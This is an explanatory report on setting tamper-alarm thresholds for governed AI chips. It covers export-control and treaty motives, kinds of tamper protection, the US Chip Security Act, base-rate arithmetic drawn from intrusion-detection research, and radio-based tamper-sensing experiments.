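# Setting tamper-alarm thresholds for governed AI chips when tampering is rare

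## Tamper alarms on governed AI chips and the two ways they can be wrong

A governed AI chip is a data-centre AI processor that carries, or is subject to, a mechanism for checking compliance with a law, a licence or an agreement. The mechanism might report the chip's location, count the computation it performs, or keep it from running without a valid licence. Someone who alters the chip's hardware or software may be able to defeat the mechanism, so many proposals include sensors or checks that would reveal alteration. A tamper alarm is the signal that a sensor reading or check has crossed the threshold for suspected tampering.

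A tamper alarm can sound for a chip that nobody has tampered with, or fail to sound for one that somebody has. Raising the alarm's threshold reduces false alarms from loose cables and ageing parts, but also lets more tampering go undetected, because faint traces no longer set off the alarm. If tampering is rare and harmless faults are common, most alarms can be false even with a good sensor.

### Who might alter a chip, and who wants to know

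Export controls are the most immediate reason to check chips for tampering. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers work around the restrictions. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that mechanisms on the chip could prevent or limit its use by unauthorised buyers. Smugglers don't need to alter a chip to smuggle it, but if chips must report their location, smugglers gain from being able to falsify the report.

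Governments that signed a treaty to report or limit large training runs would want the same assurance, because each side would rely on measurements from hardware in the other side's possession.

Most work on chip security protects a chip's user from outsiders who want the user's secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that when chips are governed, the attacker may be the user, who has the chip and can open it. The user might interfere with the meter that logs computation, so that the chip can do more work than its licence allows, or copy the private key with which the chip signs its reports and use it to sign false ones.

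How hard an attacker will try depends on money and on the fear of discovery. O'Gara and colleagues adopt three settings that Onni Aarne and colleagues defined in the CNAS report:

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid getting caught.
- In an openly adversarial setting, attackers will spend very significant resources and do not care who finds out.

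The covert setting would include a state that cheats on a treaty it still claims to honour, while the open setting would include one that has left the treaty and kept the chips. The prospect of an alarm deters only attackers who mind being discovered. Against an open attacker, an alarm helps only if a response follows quickly enough to stop the attacker from using the chip.

### Degrees of protection

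People use "tamper-proof" loosely. O'Gara and colleagues separate several terms, and the differences decide what an alarm is for:

- Tamper-proof hardware makes tampering impossible within the capabilities and budget of any relevant attacker.
- Tamper-resistant hardware raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers but not all of them.
- Tamper-evident hardware does not prevent tampering, but lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened.
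- Tamper-responding hardware (O'Gara and colleagues write "tamper-respondent") acts when it detects tampering, for instance by deleting its keys when someone opens the enclosure.

A false alarm in a tamper-evident design leads to an unnecessary inspection, but in a tamper-responding design it may disable or destroy the chip. The responses that O'Gara and colleagues list include deleting the key that a processor needs to boot, blowing fuses, and igniting a thin layer of reactive particles on the surface of the silicon. An alarm that triggers this kind of response therefore needs a far lower false-alarm rate than one that only alerts an inspector.

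Several authors think tamper evidence is enough for many purposes. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a secure enclosure around the accelerator (the AI processor) and a separate processor inside it that checks compliance. They argue that for verifying what a chip has done, the enclosure need only ensure that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. For promises about what a chip will do in future, they want an enclosure that can permanently disable the accelerator before an attacker gets through. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also argues against requiring absolute tamper-proofing, and uses International Atomic Energy Agency inspections as the model. CNAS says tamper evidence could suffice if occasional physical inspections are possible, and an alarm does lose most of its value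 if no inspector can follow it up.

### What sets off an alarm

A benign fault is a hardware, software or environmental event that can raise an alarm when nobody has tampered with the chip. Each common kind of check has its own benign faults. The causes below are ordinary engineering possibilities, and how often each occurs on AI chips must be measured.

An enclosure sensor monitors the housing around a chip, a server or a rack. O'Gara and colleagues describe one design that uses an active mesh to detect intrusion. Another broadcasts radio waves inside the enclosure and measures how they reflect and propagate, since a breach would probably change the pattern. A technician who opens the housing to replace a failed part would disturb both the mesh and the radio pattern.

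Electrical sensors apply the same principle to less visible signals. They track properties of the enclosure such as capacitance and resistance, and an anomalous reading suggests that someone has drilled, cut or probed the enclosure. Temperature also changes these properties, and AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so a change in workload or a failing fan can shift the reading.

An identity or attestation check is cryptographic. In remote attestation, a verifier asks over a network for proof of the chip's identity and the software it is running. The proof fails if someone has replaced the firmware with a modified version. It can also fail after a legitimate update if the verifier's list of approved versions is out of date. In a stricter variant, the chip derives its secret key from tiny manufacturing variations in its enclosure, so physical damage makes the derivation fail. The designer has to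 allow for ageing, which also changes the enclosure.

In a location check, a trusted server at a position known to the verifier sends the chip a message. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay before the reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. A network outage produces a missed response, and congestion produces a late one, which makes the chip look farther away. Unlike a mesh alarm, a missed response is not by itself evidence that anyone opened the hardware. Someone may have moved the chip or blocked the reply, or no one may have done anything.

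A seal is the simplest device of the group. It breaks when someone opens the housing, but rough handling in transit may also break it.

In a large cluster, even rare faults can produce a steady workload. O'Gara and colleagues warn that false alerts from tamper-responding enclosures could interfere with training, and that even a small rate per chip could cause operational trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips. They don't give a rate, but if each chip hypothetically gave one false alert every ten years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 1,000 a year, or nearly three a day. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of frontier developers using more than 100,000 chips to train a system. At 100,000 chips, the same rate would produce about 27 false alerts a day.

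Petrie and Aarne list infrequent false positives as a design goal, alongside a requirement that the system either allow regular maintenance or tolerate partial hardware failure. The two goals are in tension because the sensor has to distinguish every authorised opening of an enclosure from an attack.

### What exists and what is still a proposal

Much of the cryptographic technology is already in use. CNAS notes that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the necessary features, and that Google uses such features to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Some commercial hardware security modules, which are small hardened devices that store cryptographic keys, already erase those keys when they detect tampering. Location checks have also begun to reach the market. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*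 reports that Nvidia announced a new requirement around the start of December 2026 for "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They would have to run Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia program that can show US government auditors where the processors are.

Physical tamper detection on AI chips is much less mature. CNAS acknowledges that commercial security features are not usually built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues observe that much of the research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, and that nobody has extensively tested existing techniques on the high-performance chips that train AI models. Petrie and Aarne's plan leaves the tamper-evident enclosure to future work.

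There is a similar gap in counting computation on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but Ansari notes that they were designed for debugging and that firmware can access them. He judges that governance-grade metering still needs research and development. The CNAS team estimated that leading firms could build adequate hardware security into their chips in 18 months to four years. Ansari, drawing on the same work, adds four years for sufficiently wide deployment. Anyone choosing a threshold for a physical sensor today would therefore have to rely largely on laboratory data.

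### Whether the US Chip Security Act requires tamper detection

The Chip Security Act would be the closest thing in US law to a mandate for governed chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026. The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) records a voice vote. A week before the vote, a co-founder of Super Micro, a server maker, had been indicted for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

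The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, included the measure. In early December House and Senate leaders approved attaching it to the final defence package, and the Senate Banking Committee's chairman gave the last sign-off, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Congress had not yet released the package or voted on it.

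Huizenga (2026) offered a version of the Act for the House defence bill in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that each covered chip sent abroad have a mechanism for reliably verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern. The mechanism could be periodic on-site audits, attestations by a reliable company that keeps control of the chips, location pings, or another method that Commerce finds convincing. Commerce could therefore write a rule that involves no tamper sensor.

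The Chip Security Act addresses tampering in two secondary provisions. First, the implementing rule may require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not reached anyone barred from having it, including when there is evidence of tampering or attempted tampering. The March committee text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), made this reporting mandatory, but the June text changed "includes" to "may include". Second, Commerce must study ways to prevent tampering, with a first assessment due within two years of enactment, and may then require better mechanisms. On Rehman's reading, these might not arrive until about four years after the Act passes.

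The June text gives companies "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism before they must report its failure, which in effect allows for benign faults. It specifies no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so Commerce would have to define "reliable verification" and "significant confidence" numerically. The text also doesn't direct anyone to require a kill switch, so chips that disable themselves fall outside the mandate. Eastland's sources described the changes to the bill in the final negotiations as minimal, but whether reporting tampering is compulsory depends on which wording reaches the final package.

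### Four outcomes, and an example fleet

Every check ends in one of four ways.

| | Somebody tampered | Nobody tampered |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | True alarm | False alarm |
| **No alarm** | Miss | Correct silence |

The detection rate is the probability of an alarm given tampering, and the miss rate is one minus the detection rate. The false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm given no tampering. These rates alone don't give the probability that a particular alarm is true, because that also depends on what fraction of chips have been tampered with.

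A false-alarm rate means little without its unit. The invented rate used earlier, one false alert per chip every ten years, is 0.1 per chip-year. For a chip checked once a week, that is about 0.002 per check. If a supplier quotes the per-check figure and a regulator takes it as an annual rate, the regulator will expect about one-fiftieth as many false alarms as the supplier does.

The calculations from here on use an invented fleet of 1,000,000 governed chips, 10 of which have been tampered with. Each chip gets one automated check a week, with a detection rate of 90% per check. The base rate, meaning the share of all chips that have been tampered with, whether or not they raise an alarm, is therefore 1 in 100,000. The 10 is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. It is not based on smuggling estimates, which count diverted chips rather than altered ones.

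In an average week, the checks on this fleet produce nine true alarms and miss one altered chip. The other 999,990 checks are on unaltered chips, so any alarm they produce is false.

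## Why most alarms are false when tampering is rare

The sensor in the example fleet catches 90% of altered chips. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of unaltered chips, each weekly sweep produces about 1,000 false alarms and nine true ones, because there are 99,999 unaltered chips for every altered one. An inspector who follows up an alarm at random then has less than a 1% chance of finding an altered chip.

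### Bayes' theorem for an alarm

The share of true alarms is the probability of tampering given an alarm. Bayes' theorem computes it from the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate per check *f*:

share of true alarms = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator is the fraction of all checks that end in a true alarm. The denominator adds the fraction that end in a false alarm, so the theorem divides true alarms by all alarms.

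The odds form is easier to use by hand. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't, so odds of 1 to 4 mean a probability of 20%.

odds of tampering after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (*d* ÷ *f*)

The last term is the likelihood ratio of an alarm, which is how many times more probable an alarm is with tampering than without it. For the sensor above, it is 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900. Multiplying the prior odds of tampering, 1 to 99,999, by 900 gives odds of about 1 to 111 after the alarm. The alarm is strong evidence, but tampering is still unlikely because it was so improbable beforehand.

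People who face this kind of problem without the formula tend to give the test's accuracy as the answer. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, defined the base-rate fallacy as letting evidence about the particular case dominate the background frequency. The idea comes from the psychology of judgement. Meehl and Rosen warned clinicians about the error in 1955, and Kahneman and Tversky first studied it in the laboratory in 1973.

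In Bar-Hillel's main example, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness who identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time says the cab in a hit-and-run was green. The odds that it was green are (15 ÷ 85) × (80 ÷ 20), or 12 to 17, which is a probability of 41%. The median answer among Bar-Hillel's subjects was 80%. She concluded that people ignore the base rate because it seems irrelevant to the case at hand, not because they can't combine two uncertain facts.

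The same mistake is easy to make with physical sensors. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns of this mistake in software that checks images of structures for damage. A datasheet could list both of a tamper sensor's error rates, but not how many chips in the field have been tampered with.

### Axelsson's example from computer security

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Stefan Axelsson applied the theorem to intrusion detection, the automated search for break-ins to computer systems. He imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations that writes 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, which gives a base rate of 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000. He based the ten records per intrusion on his earlier study of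 the traces that intruders leave in system logs, but the two intrusions a day were a guess that he considered reasonable.

Axelsson treated ten records as one event, so his detector makes 100,000 decisions a day, two of them about intrusions. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises one false alarm a day on average. If it catches both intrusions, about two-thirds of its alarms are true (Axelsson gives 66%). With a detection rate of 70%, which he thought more realistic, the share is 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises an average of 100 false alarms a day, and at most about 2% of its alarms are true.

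The false-alarm rate dominates these results because it applies to nearly every decision. With Axelsson's base rate, the formula multiplies the detection rate by 0.00002 and the false-alarm rate by 0.99998. Raising detection from 70% to the maximum of 100% improves the odds that an alarm is true by a factor of only 1.43. A tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate improves those odds tenfold and would raise the probability that an alarm is true from Axelsson's 58% to 93%. The detection rate still determines how many intrusions, or altered chips, go unnoticed.

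When the detector is silent, it is almost always correct, because almost no chips have been tampered with. In the example fleet, 99.999% of chips are unaltered, so a dead sensor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.999% of the time. For this reason, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, rejects accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, as a measure of intrusion detectors. Accuracy gives a correct silence the same weight as a caught attack, even though correct silences are extremely numerous and have no value to the defender.

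A longer version of Axelsson's article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared the false-alarm rate he required, 1 in 100,000, with published tests of real detectors. In one of those studies, every detector that flagged unusual behaviour had a false-alarm rate at least ten times too high. He estimated that between one in ten and one in 1,000 of the weaker systems' alarms would be true. A few other detectors came close to the requirement, though he left open whether they would do as well in the field.

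### One sweep of the example fleet

The example fleet has a base rate of 1 in 100,000, half of Axelsson's. The table shows one weekly sweep at three false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate per check | True alarms | False alarms | Share of true alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | about 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | about 1 | 90% |

True and false alarms are equally common when the false-alarm rate equals the detection rate multiplied by the base rate, which is about 9 in 1,000,000 here. According to McHugh's *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), even a detector that catches every real event produces more false alarms than true ones whenever real events are rarer than the false-alarm rate. A sensor with one false alarm in 10,000 checks is therefore excellent if one chip in 100 has been altered, but poor if one in 100,000 has. Estimating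 which base rate is closer to the truth is a separate problem, because there are no past cases to count.

Laboratory trials can hide this effect. Erbacher cites a data set for testing intrusion detectors in which 40% of the samples were attacks. If a supplier tested the 1-in-1,000 sensor on a batch in which 40% of the chips were altered, 99.8% of its alarms would be true. In the example fleet, only 0.9% of the same sensor's alarms would be true, even with the same error rates. A buyer can use the trial's detection and false-alarm rates if conditions in the field are similar, but needs to recalculate the share of true alarms using the fleet's own base rate.

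### Chips already altered and chips newly altered

The table assumes that ten altered chips are in place when the sweep begins. This sets the prevalence, which is the share of chips that are altered at a given moment. Incidence is the rate at which new tampering occurs. Finding and removing altered chips lowers prevalence even if incidence stays the same.

Suppose tamperers alter ten more chips each year, evenly spread, and the weekly checks eventually find all of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the 52 sweeps produce 52 false alarms a year and ten true ones, one for each altered chip. Only 10 of the 62 alarms, or about 16%, are true, although the same sensor scored 90% in the table.

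The checks keep the number of altered chips low. Each weekly check has a 90% chance of detecting an altered chip, so an altered chip lasts little more than a week. On average, only about 0.2 altered chips are present at each sweep, compared with ten in the table. The number of false alarms doesn't fall in the same way, because the million unaltered chips remain in service.

The first sweep of a new monitoring programme would check for all the tampering that had built up before monitoring began, so most of its alarms might be true. Later sweeps would check only for recent tampering, so the share of true alarms would drop. A regulator who saw that share fall from 90% to 16% might suspect that the sensors had deteriorated, even though their error rates had not changed.

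In this steady state, half of the alarms would be true if the false-alarm rate were about 1 in 5 million per check, and 90% would be true if it were about 1 in 47 million. Whether 16% is acceptable depends on what each inspection costs and how much harm a missed chip can do. The calculation holds the ten new cases a year fixed, but real tamperers might give up or try harder once the checks began to catch them.

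### What counts as one alarm

All of these results depend on whether we count alarms or chips. In the steady-state example, suppose that the inspectors leave the ten altered chips in place, perhaps to see who collects them. Over a year of weekly checks, those chips raise about 468 alarms. The unaltered chips still raise 52, almost certainly from 52 different chips. So 468 of the 520 alarms (90%) are true, but only 10 of the 62 chips that raised an alarm (16%) have been altered. The second figure is closer to an inspector's workload, because repeated alarms from the same chip don't each need a separate investigation.

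Axelsson's choice of unit matters in a similar way. If his detector classified each record separately, at the same false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, it would raise ten false alarms a day instead of one. With perfect detection it would also flag all 20 intrusion records, so two-thirds of the flagged records would come from real intrusions. But those 20 records belong to only two intrusions. If the false alarms were unrelated to one another, a security officer would have twelve incidents to investigate, of which two, or 17%, would be real.

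Critics told Axelsson that his unit was unrealistic because a detector can first set aside network traffic that could not carry an attack. It then makes far fewer difficult decisions and can tolerate a higher false-alarm rate on each. McHugh partly accepted the criticism and thought it showed how much the unit mattered. He pointed out that the US defence research agency DARPA had set a goal of 0.1% for false alarms but still needed to specify "0.1% of what". He argued that the right unit is the body of information the detector uses to decide whether to raise an alarm.

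For a chip, that unit might be far smaller than a weekly check. For example, an enclosure sensor might measure electrical resistance once a second, or 604,800 times a week, and send a weekly report that raises an alarm if any reading was abnormal. If "one in a million" is the error rate per reading and the errors are independent, an unaltered chip has a 45% chance of a false alarm every week, and the example fleet would produce about 450,000 false alarms a week. If "one in a million" is the error rate per weekly report, the fleet would produce one.

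Erbacher's re-examination of Axelsson considers a campus network that received 2.5 terabytes a day in 2011, or about 120 million packets (the small blocks in which networks carry data) an hour. At a false-positive rate of 0.37%, which Erbacher considered typical or even optimistic for research systems, that traffic would produce about 442,700 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alerts an hour, one shift would need about 36,900 analysts, and four shifts would need about 147,600.

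Erbacher's figure assumes that an analyst examines every flagged packet separately, which no organisation does. He acknowledges that the problem is less severe when the unit is a session (a whole exchange between two computers), and that software could remove duplicate alerts. He also cites a survey in which 37% of large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. The staffing estimate is therefore best read as a warning about multiplying a small percentage by a very large number of decisions, not as a prediction of what a well-designed alarm system would cost to run.

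The share of true alarms can also fall when alarms are counted by data centre instead of by chip. Suppose the example fleet occupies 100 data centres with 10,000 chips each, and all ten altered chips are in one of them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per check, 47% of the alarms in a sweep are true. The nine true alarms all come from one data centre, but the ten or so false alarms are scattered, so about nine of the other 99 data centres have at least one. An inspectorate that sends a team to every data centre with an alarm will find an altered chip at about one in ten of them. It would do better to visit the data centre with nine alarms first.

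False alarms can also be counted per unit of time. NIST (2003), the US standards agency, defined the false-alarm measure for an intrusion detector as the rate in a given environment during a particular time frame. McHugh objected to evaluators plotting false alarms per day, because that figure depends on how much traffic the detector processed as well as on its quality. He estimated that realistic traffic might raise the daily figures in one DARPA evaluation by a factor of 10 to 100. For chips, the per-check rate is the right measure for comparing two sensors, but an inspectorate needs the annual number for planning. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000,000 per check, moving the example fleet from weekly to hourly checks would raise its false alarms from 52 to 8,760 a year.

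The term "false-alarm rate" can mislead because papers define it differently. Erbacher found that some papers on intrusion detection used it for the share of innocent events that raise an alarm, as we do here. Others used it for the share of alarms that are false, and some used it for the miss rate. In the example fleet, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 false alarms a week under the first definition and about one every 11 weeks under the second. Many of Erbacher's examples came from the first five pages of a Google Scholar search, so they show that the confusion exists but not how common it is. A buyer can find out which definition a supplier uses by asking for the formula and the raw counts.

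### Faults that arrive together

We have assumed so far that false alarms are independent, but many benign faults would affect a large number of chips at once. For example, if the list of approved firmware is out of date, every chip running the new version could fail attestation on the same day.

Suppose false alarms in the example fleet average ten a week, the 1-in-100,000 rate, but all of them come from a bad update that causes 1,000 chips to raise false alarms in one week out of 100. The same ten altered chips stay in place throughout. Over the 100 weeks there are 900 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so 47% of alarms are still true overall. But every alarm is true in 99 of those weeks, and only 0.9% are true in the week of the update. An inspector who knew about the update could judge alarms much more accurately than the 47% average allows by treating that week's alarms separately.

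Clustering can make diagnosis easier, but it makes staffing harder, because an inspectorate sized for 19 alarms a week would suddenly face more than 1,000. It also makes a quiet trial period weak evidence that false alarms will stay rare, since a supplier could run the system for a year without encountering the fault that causes most of them. *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) describes a 1990 study of a university department's network in which none of the anomalies were malicious. They came from a flood of broadcast messages, a malfunctioning machine, a new network protocol and a graduate student's project.

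### When tampering is not rare

Gates and Taylor also challenged the premise that attacks are rare. On one arbitrarily chosen day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside machines scanned the laboratory's network and made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of successful incoming connections. If a scan counts as an attack, attacks were the norm and the base-rate problem largely disappears.

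If scans count as attacks, attacks are no longer rare, but only because the definition now includes events that many defenders don't care about. McHugh observed that many sites would choose to ignore scans, which are easy to detect but frequent and seldom lead to anything serious. An agreement on AI chips could have the same problem. If it defined every unannounced opening of a housing as tampering, the base rate would rise and more alarms would be true, but many of the true ones would involve technicians who replaced a fan without filing a form. Gates and Taylor nevertheless agreed with Axelsson about false alarms, and noted that even a 1% false-alarm rate could produce thousands of alerts a day on a busy network.

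The base rate can also be high because investigators have chosen where to look. Suppose customs officers seize 1,000 chips from a suspected smuggler and somebody has altered ten of them, a base rate of 1%. The sensor with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would now raise nine true alarms and about one false one, whereas only 0.9% of its alarms were true across the fleet. To get the same result from a sweep of all 1,000,000 chips in the fleet, inspectors would need a sensor with a false-alarm rate a thousand times lower.

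## Measuring how well a sensor separates tampering from benign faults

The false-alarm rates used so far were assumptions. To measure them, a tester compares many readings from unaltered chips with readings from chips altered on purpose. Several published experiments found that tamper sensors could catch every attack without a false alarm. However, each experiment used between 1 and 39 devices, so they provide little evidence about how often a sensor would raise a false alarm in a fleet of a million chips.

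### Two overlapping distributions

Signal detection theory is the standard way to describe this comparison. Suppose a sensor measures the electrical resistance of a mesh around a chip. Readings from unaltered chips average 100 ohms, with a standard deviation of 0.5 ohms. Cutting one wire adds 2 ohms on average and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The readings then form two overlapping bell curves, centred on 100 and 102 ohms.

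The tester chooses a threshold, and any reading above it raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of the unaltered curve that lies above the threshold, and the detection rate is the share of the altered curve that does. A higher threshold lowers both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold.

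The separation, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Here it is 2 ÷ 0.5, or 4. Moving the threshold doesn't change d′, which rises only with a better sensor, a quieter environment or a cruder attack.

d′ depends heavily on which readings go into the standard deviation. If the tester measures one chip repeatedly on a bench at a constant temperature, the standard deviation might be 0.1 ohms, and d′ would be 20. Readings from many chips, with changing workloads and failing fans, might bring d′ back to 4. An alarm has to distinguish tampering from benign faults as well as from normal operation, so the set of unaltered chips needs to include some with those faults.

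If both curves are normal (the standard bell shape) with equal spread, we can calculate the d′ that a given pair of error rates requires. For a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the threshold must be 3.09 standard deviations above the unaltered average. To catch 90% of altered chips, their average must be 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold, so the required d′ is about 4.4. At the same detection rate, the required d′ is about 5.5 for a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and about 6.0 for 1 in 1,000,000.

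Cutting false alarms a thousandfold therefore requires raising d′ by only about 1.7. But this figure relies on the normal curve's tails, which thin out extremely fast, and real readings may not follow them.

### The best test when both distributions are known

Resistance is a single number, so a natural rule is to raise an alarm when it gets too high. Other sensors produce hundreds of numbers at once, or readings for which higher doesn't always mean more suspicious. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933, shows that the best rule for any kind of reading is to raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio of the reading itself exceeds a fixed value. No other test with the same false-alarm rate has a higher detection rate.

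In this invented example, a loose connector sends the sensor off the scale.

| Reading | Share of unaltered chips | Share of altered chips | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 99.989% | 35% | 0.35 |
| Raised | 0.001% | 60% | 60,000 |
| Off the scale | 0.01% | 5% | 500 |

A rule that raises an alarm for any reading above normal detects 65% of altered chips, with 11 false alarms per 100,000 checks. If the rule ignores off-the-scale readings, it detects 60%, with one false alarm per 100,000 checks. In the example fleet, ignoring those readings would cut false alarms from about 110 a week to 10, but would miss about one more altered chip every two weeks.

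The Neyman-Pearson lemma shows which sensor readings should trigger an alarm. Each reading has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability on altered chips divided by its probability on unaltered ones. A tester who flags the readings with the highest ratios first, until the false-alarm rate reaches its limit, detects the most altered chips possible at that rate. Replacing any of those readings with ones that have lower ratios, while keeping the false-alarm rate the same, would detect fewer.

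With two normal curves of equal spread, the likelihood ratio rises with the reading, so a threshold on the reading is the best test. This no longer holds if tampering can push the reading either way or makes it more variable, because a very low reading is then suspicious too.

A sensor that sends only an alarm leaves out how strongly its reading points to tampering. The earlier sensor, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, has a d′ of 4.4 if its readings are normally distributed. The likelihood ratio of 900 for its alarms is an average over weak and strong readings. A reading that only just crosses the threshold has a ratio of about 52, which puts the chance of tampering in the example fleet at about 1 in 1,900. A reading five standard deviations above the benign mean has a ratio of about 220,000, which raises the chance to 69%. An inspector who sees the readings can check the chip with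 the higher reading first.

The guarantee applies only if the tester knows both distributions. Unaltered chips are plentiful, but readings from altered chips depend on what the attacker does. Many experimenters therefore record a reference reading from an untouched device and raise an alarm when a later reading differs too much from it. This rule may work well, but the lemma doesn't show it is the best one.

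### Why the area under the ROC curve misleads

Researchers often summarise a sensor by the area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen altered chip gives a higher reading than a randomly chosen unaltered one. A sensor no better than chance scores 50%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

When tampering is rare, nearly all of this area comes from thresholds that nobody would use. False-alarm rates below 1 in 100,000 occupy the leftmost hundred-thousandth of the plot, so a sensor's performance there barely affects the total. The next table gives the area and the detection rates for four values of d′, again assuming normal curves with equal spread.

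| d′ | Area under the curve | Detection at 1 in 1,000 | Detection at 1 in 100,000 | Detection at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.3% | 46% | 10% | 4% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 82% | 40% | 23% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 97% | 77% | 60% |
| 6 | 99.999% | 99.8% | 96% | 89% |

A sensor with an area of 98.3% sounds excellent, but misses nine altered chips in ten at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

The area can also rank two sensors in the wrong order. For example, a seal might break in 92% of attacks, almost never break otherwise, and give no information about the other 8% of attacks. Its area is 96%, lower than the 98.3% of the sensor with a d′ of 3. But at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000,000, the seal catches 92% of attacks and the other sensor catches 4%.

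A more useful report gives the detection rate for each kind of attack at a stated false-alarm rate per check, along with the number of devices and trials behind both figures. If it includes an ROC curve, the false-alarm axis should be logarithmic so that readers can distinguish rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. They can then choose a point on the curve by weighing the cost of inspections against the harm from undetected tampering.

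### Radio waves inside a working server

One experiment shows what goes into a single pair of error rates. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) put two antennas inside the metal case of a running Dell server. A laboratory instrument sent a signal from one antenna to the other at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz and recorded the strength received at each frequency. The waves reflect off everything in the case, so the 500 strengths together act as a fingerprint of the interior.

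A robot lowered a 1 mm thick metal needle through holes in the lid, to a depth of 40 mm, to imitate someone probing the circuits. The lid had 636 holes, but the components inside left room for the needle under only 170 of them. A first pass with the fans off showed that the radio signal covered part of the case poorly, so Staat and colleagues limited the later tests to 117 holes in the region it covered well.

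They then needed a single number for how far each reading had moved from the reference. At each frequency, if *a* is the current strength and *b* the reference strength, the distance is:

distance = 1 − 2*ab* ÷ (*a*² + *b*²)

The distance is 0 when the strengths are equal and 0.2 when one is double the other, and it approaches 1 as they move further apart. Because it depends only on the ratio of the strengths, a change at a weak frequency counts as much as the same proportional change at a strong one. The final score is the average distance over all frequencies.

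The main test lasted ten days. Software switched the processors between idle and full load in a cycle of about three hours, which changed their temperature by more than 20°C. The distance from the reference rose and fell with the load even with no needle in the case. Most needle positions still stood out, but the scores with and without the needle overlapped.

Staat and colleagues reduced the overlap by calibrating the sensor before the attacks began. They took 300 readings under random processor loads, found the largest distance at each frequency, and discarded the 30% of frequencies where it was greatest. This step uses no information about attacks, so a manufacturer could calibrate each server without putting needles into it. After calibration, the two sets of scores overlapped only slightly, and only at some times.

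With the threshold set so that no reading from the untampered server crossed it, the sensor detected the needle at 114 to 116 of the 117 holes (97% to 99%), with the number varying over the ten days. Radio chips that cost less than $5 each, used in place of the laboratory instrument, detected it at 90 to 108 holes (77% to 92%).

The absence of false alarms follows from how Staat and colleagues chose the threshold, so it isn't a separate finding about the sensor. The detection rate also leaves out the part of the case that the sensor covers poorly. If the sensor missed every needle in the 53 usable holes outside the test region, it would detect only about 67% of insertions across all 170. Staat and colleagues say a designer would have to add antennas to protect a poorly covered region.

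### What a fan does to the threshold

In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues tried the method in a desktop computer. A robot inserted a 0.3 mm thick needle 20 mm deep at 250 positions. They also added a reconfigurable intelligent surface, which is a circuit board with 64 small reflectors. Software can switch each reflector between two states, which changes how radio waves travel around the case.

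The threshold was the largest distance measured without tampering. With 7 GHz of bandwidth, the sensor missed none of the 250 insertions. Radio regulators may not allow such a wide signal, so the tests also included much narrower ones. With 20 MHz of bandwidth at one of the better frequencies, and the surface left in a fixed setting, the sensor missed 77.2% of insertions.

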